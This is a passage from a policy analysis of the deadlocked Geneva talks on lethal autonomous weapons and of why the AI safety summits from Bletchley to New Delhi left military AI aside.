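But Russia wanted the group to continue. If the Geneva talks had collapsed, treaty supporters would have had a reason to negotiate somewhere else, where Russia had no veto. This may explain why Russia accepted the word "elaborate" instead of blocking everything.

The United States opposed binding rules but worked for a different process. In September it asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. On the opening day, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). The US military had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before.

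There is less evidence on Israel. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye resisted binding rules. In September, Israel had said that the expert group's report left open the nature of any outcome and that Israel was ready to continue discussions.

India's position is harder to classify. AFP quotes Lex International, which in September called India one of the "key opponents of negotiations", alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. India's statement that month supports a milder description. India wanted the review conference to endorse the agreed elements and give the group enough time "to continue deliberations", and it suggested that states compare how they apply the elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and against parallel sets of rules, but accepted that states might discuss "a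 specific instrument" as long as they took everyone's concerns into account.

India thus preferred further discussion to a treaty mandate, but the EU diplomats did not name it among the states that blocked negotiations in November, and Associated Press, AFP and Løvold report no Indian objection that week. A few days later, India called at the UN Security Council for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). That appeal is compatible with either voluntary guidelines or a treaty.

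China said in September that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. It did not say whether that mandate should be to negotiate a treaty. Iran did not speak in the September debate. The same accounts of the November conference do not name either country as a holdout.

Under a consensus rule, though, a state's silence is weak evidence that it would accept a proposal, because a state that dislikes the proposal can leave the objection to Russia and avoid the blame. If Russia had accepted "negotiate", another government might have had to object openly, or might have let the proposal pass. The record of that week is not enough to determine how many states would have vetoed it.

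### Consensus or a treaty without the military powers

Singapore made the main argument for consensus in September, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons did not join it. A treaty adopted over Russia's objection, for example, would not restrict Russia's weapons unless Russia joined. South Korea also wanted all major states in the process.

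The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war is good evidence for this view. The parties adopted it by consensus, and China, India, Russia and the United States all joined, though none of them has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty. To reach agreement, the parties accepted softer wording, and many of the protocol's duties apply only where they are "feasible".

Treaty supporters reply that the two treaties negotiated outside the CCW achieved more than the CCW was likely to. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Ten years later, Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and that treaty was finished in 2008. Members of the landmine treaty have since destroyed more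 than 50 million stockpiled mines. Amnesty International UK saw the same conditions in the 2021 deadlock, when a powerful minority blocked a majority that wanted new law.

Supporters of strict rules have used the veto too. In 2011 the United States pushed for a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. Members of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions rejected it because it would have given new legal cover to weapons they had banned.

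The precedent of the landmine treaty has weakened, however. Swissinfo notes that several countries have withdrawn from it. They include Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. A LAWS treaty without Russia would put these countries in the same position. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, which inspectors can count in a depot, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

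A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could still set common rules for the states that joined and put political pressure on the rest. Kahn suggested in 2021 that failure in Geneva might be a good thing, and Løvold concluded after the 2026 conference that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Some treaty supporters disagree. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW, and Brazil called the convention the best path but said states could not follow it indefinitely. The new mandate makes leaving Geneva harder to justify before 2028, since opponents can answer that states are already working on an instrument there.

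## Whether this resistance kept military AI out of the AI safety summits

The AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) dealt with the dangers of advanced AI but left military uses almost entirely aside. Governments were arguing about weapons at separate meetings in Geneva and New York. The timing makes it unlikely that objections from Russia, India and other opponents of new rules set the scope of the first summit. The UK government's published papers on Bletchley also do not support the explanation that these states had made military AI too contentious to include.

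### What the summits covered

The UK chose a narrow subject for the Bletchley summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction published before the event, said it would focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. It singled out the dangers of misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Its discussion of misuse referred to "non-state actors", so a country's own military use of AI fell outside the focus.

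The government also left out misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, explaining that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with them. It gave no such explanation for military AI, which the introduction does not mention.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Six of them (China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) voted against or abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Russia did not attend the summit.

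In Seoul, the leaders of ten states and the EU endorsed cooperation on safety science (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). China and India were not among them, though India joined a broader statement by ministers the next day.

France widened the agenda at the Paris summit. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a shift away from the catastrophic risks of frontier models and towards access, jobs, sustainability and public benefit. Sixty-two states signed the main statement, including China and India but not the United Kingdom or the United States. Russia was not invited.

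Military AI was a marginal topic at the Paris summit. According to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, an account by a panellist from the Dutch research institute HCSS, a panel discussed the development of AI for military use, and the summit produced a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. This declaration was separate from the main statement, so a state could sign the main statement without taking any position on weapons.

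India organised the New Delhi summit around seven themes, including skills, science, inclusion and "safe and trusted AI". None concerned military uses. More than 80 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the closing declaration.

### When the UK ruled defence out

The UK excluded defence from the summit well before the UN vote. In mid-2023 the government told Parliament that work on the summit's "exact scope" was continuing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. On 7 September James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that defence "will not be included" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The First Committee voted on 1 November, the day the summit opened, so its vote cannot have influenced the decision.

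Other governments also had little time to get defence removed from the agenda, because the UK's two representatives for the summit began formal discussions with them only in early September. Informal contacts may have started sooner, but the public record contains no earlier draft agenda that included defence.

The UK already knew these states' positions from the CCW, where talks had stalled at the 2021 review conference. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, said at the September hearing that Russia had used the CCW's consensus rule as a veto, and asked whether the UK would make autonomous weapons a significant part of the summit. Cartlidge replied that the CCW was an effective forum and that Russia would "present issues and challenges" there. He did not answer the question about the summit.

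This exchange comes closer than anything else in the UK's public record to linking the two subjects, but it does not show that one caused the other. Cartlidge gave no reason when he said that defence was excluded, and he said it before Browne mentioned Russia. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did not blame other states for the omission when she reported to the House of Commons a week after the summit. The government did not blame them either in its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, which discussed the Bletchley Declaration and international rules on weapons. The claim that resistance in Geneva narrowed the Bletchley agenda is therefore an inference, though private planning papers might still confirm it.

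The resistance could have influenced the later summits, because by then every host knew how states had voted. But earlier summits had already treated AI safety as a civilian subject, and France included weapons in its summit even though the same states had not dropped their objections.

### Why the hosts may have left it out

The UK's interest in frontier models explains much of why military AI was left out. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the US research institute CSIS, notes that the government defined the summit's scope precisely. That scope excluded many subjects that no foreign power opposed. When an MP complained that the creative industries had been shut out, Donelan answered that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

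This explanation has a weakness. Armed forces can use frontier models too, so a focus on them does not by itself rule out military uses. The UK also allowed for some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include a weapon's targeting software. In Paris, France abandoned the narrow focus on frontier AI but still kept weapons out of the main statement.

The existence of other forums partly explains why military AI was left out. The UK wanted the summit to complement existing international work rather than duplicate it. It gave the OECD and the Council of Europe as examples, but not the CCW or REAIM, the summits on responsible military AI. However, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) calls the CCW's expert group the most appropriate place to advance negotiations on autonomous weapons and describes the UK's prominent role at the first REAIM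 summit.

South Korea's conduct supports the same conclusion. It hosted the AI safety summit in May 2024 and the second REAIM summit in September, both in Seoul. It was evidently willing to discuss both civilian and military AI, and having a separate meeting for each gave it a practical reason to keep the two subjects apart.

The UK also had its own military reasons to avoid the subject, regardless of what Russia or India thought. In its reply to the Lords, the UK government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because campaigners and other states might use it as a starting point for a ban. It called this prospect a "threat to UK Defence interests" and said adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain legitimate research while ignoring the limits themselves. A summit debate on military AI could have created similar pressure, though the government never gave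 that as its reason for excluding defence.

The United States was willing to discuss military AI on terms it had drafted. On the day Bletchley opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that about 30 other countries had joined the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its signatories agree that military use of AI must comply with international law and stay within a responsible human chain of command. The declaration is not legally binding, and China, India and Russia did not join it. Its launch outside the summit suggests Washington preferred a non-binding text among willing states to a wider negotiation.

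Another possible motive for leaving out defence was to keep China and India involved. Donelan told the Commons that substantive conversation about AI was impossible without the leading AI nations, and she presented China's signature as a major achievement, since sceptics had predicted that China would not come or would refuse to sign. She did not say that China signed because defence was left out.

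The UK could also hold sensitive discussions at the summit without China. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders discussed testing new models for national security and other risks. The UK government (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, the UK and the EU as participants, but not China or India. If the UK had wanted a session on military AI, it could have restricted attendance in the same way.

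Known opposition to weapons rules may have contributed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Russia was not at the Bletchley summit, so it could not have blocked anything there. The UK had already convened a UN Security Council debate on AI and international security in July 2023, with China and Russia present. Officials may still have expected objections from India or China and avoided the subject without recording why.

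The New Delhi summit was different because India controlled the agenda. India has long held that autonomous weapons belong in the CCW, which is a plausible reason for leaving them out. General hostility to discussing the subject is a poor explanation, because by then India had voted for both the 2025 resolution on these weapons and the one on military AI. India had also inherited a summit series that already focused on civilian AI.

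### What happened when a summit did take up military AI

Governments avoided military AI at the safety summits but discussed it at REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM meeting in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. In a non-binding statement, participants agreed to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

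The table compares REAIM with the safety summits by the number of states that endorsed each meeting's main text, excluding organisations such as the EU. For the safety summit in Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signatories than the leaders' text.

| Meeting | Subject | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (REAIM), February 2023 | Military AI | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
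| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 | No | Yes |
| Seoul (REAIM), September 2024 | Military AI | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public benefits of AI | 62 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain (REAIM), February 2026 | Military AI | 35 | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic and social uses of AI | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

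The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first REAIM summit, and Russia has endorsed none of the three texts. India took part in the first two summits but endorsed neither outcome. Iran's complaint about a meeting that deliberately excluded some states shows the drawback of leaving governments out, which is that they can dismiss a text they had no chance to shape.

China endorsed a mild, voluntary text on military AI in The Hague earlier in the same year as the Bletchley summit, which counts against the idea that any mention of the subject would have kept it away from Bletchley. But the later meetings suggest that this agreement was fragile. China sent a representative to the 2024 REAIM summit but did not endorse the resulting text, which set out more specific principles. In 2026 only 35 of the 85 states attending signed, and China and the United States both declined.

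These meetings do not show how much the subject, military or civilian AI, affected which countries signed, because politics changed between them. China also declined to sign the ministers' statement at the 2024 safety summit, which covered civilian AI, and the United States, under a new administration, refused to sign the civilian statement in Paris. The closest comparison is from February 2026, when, within about two weeks, China and the United States both did not endorse a text on military AI but endorsed one on civilian AI.

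### The same limit in other bodies

The UN has set a similar limit. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the terms for a new 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and for a new Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Bruun and colleagues report that both mandates cover only non-military uses. The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote, so no roll call shows which states wanted this limit.

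Earlier UN texts suggest that the limit had broad support. In March 2024 the United States led the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which covered only the non-military domain. In July 2024 China led another, with the same limit, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. The two leading AI powers were therefore content to keep civilian and military rules separate, regardless of what Russia and India wanted.

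European governments also left military AI out of rules that Russia and India had no say in. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves out national defence. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, and India has never been a member. EU governments want to keep control of defence, and most arms treaties have their own institutions, so civilian AI rules would probably have excluded military AI even without the resistance in Geneva.

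### What a military agenda might have cost or gained

The case for leaving military AI out is that it could have undermined the UK's goals for its first summit. The UK wanted China, the United States and the main AI companies to agree that frontier models carried serious risks and to begin work on testing them. The event lasted two days and had room for about 100 participants. A dispute over weapons could have taken up that time without changing anyone's position, as a decade of talks in Geneva had shown. Even if China had accepted a weak sentence on military AI, negotiating it could have endangered a declaration whose main value was that rival powers had signed it.

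Supporters of this choice can also argue that the two subjects need different experts. The companies at Bletchley could explain how their models worked and what tests might reveal, but they had much less authority over when an army may fire, which is a question for military lawyers and commanders. On this view, a separate forum was better for both subjects, provided that it could make progress.

Critics answer that the summit ignored the most dangerous uses of AI. Computer Weekly reported that Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, called it "telling" that the government had excluded military applications, which he considered the most harmful imaginable. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee, welcomed the summit but observed that it "did not cover defence", and urged the government to lead on an international instrument for autonomous weapons, according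 to Hansard (2024).

The omission matters most for military systems that are not autonomous weapons. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside the CCW's talks on LAWS, and the safety summits did not cover it either. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) notes that international discussion has expanded since 2023 to AI used in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and cites reports of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that the informal exchanges the General Assembly ordered in 2025 were not due until June 2026 and were to end in a summary. REAIM covered the subject from early 2023, but it did so without Russia and could not make binding rules.

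The exclusion also separated the study of a model's dangers from the study of its military use. A test of whether a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen may not show whether the same model gives a commander reliable advice about a target. Defence ministries can run their own tests, and the UK Ministry of Defence worked with the country's new AI Safety Institute on threats from frontier models. Other states have little means of checking the results, but a summit could at least have asked governments to compare their methods.

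It is less certain that a military session would have led to restraint. The safety summits produced declarations and voluntary commitments, and a text on weapons would probably have been just as weak. The Lords committee asked only that the UK government apply the Bletchley principles to AI in defence. The government replied that its military principles were already well aligned with them and that it would consider applying them more explicitly.

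A separate declaration on weapons, like the one France used in Paris, might also have worked at Bletchley. It would have let willing states take a position without making China's or India's signature on the main text depend on it. It would have had little effect on states that declined to sign, but it would have put military AI before the governments and companies already discussing the risks of the underlying models.
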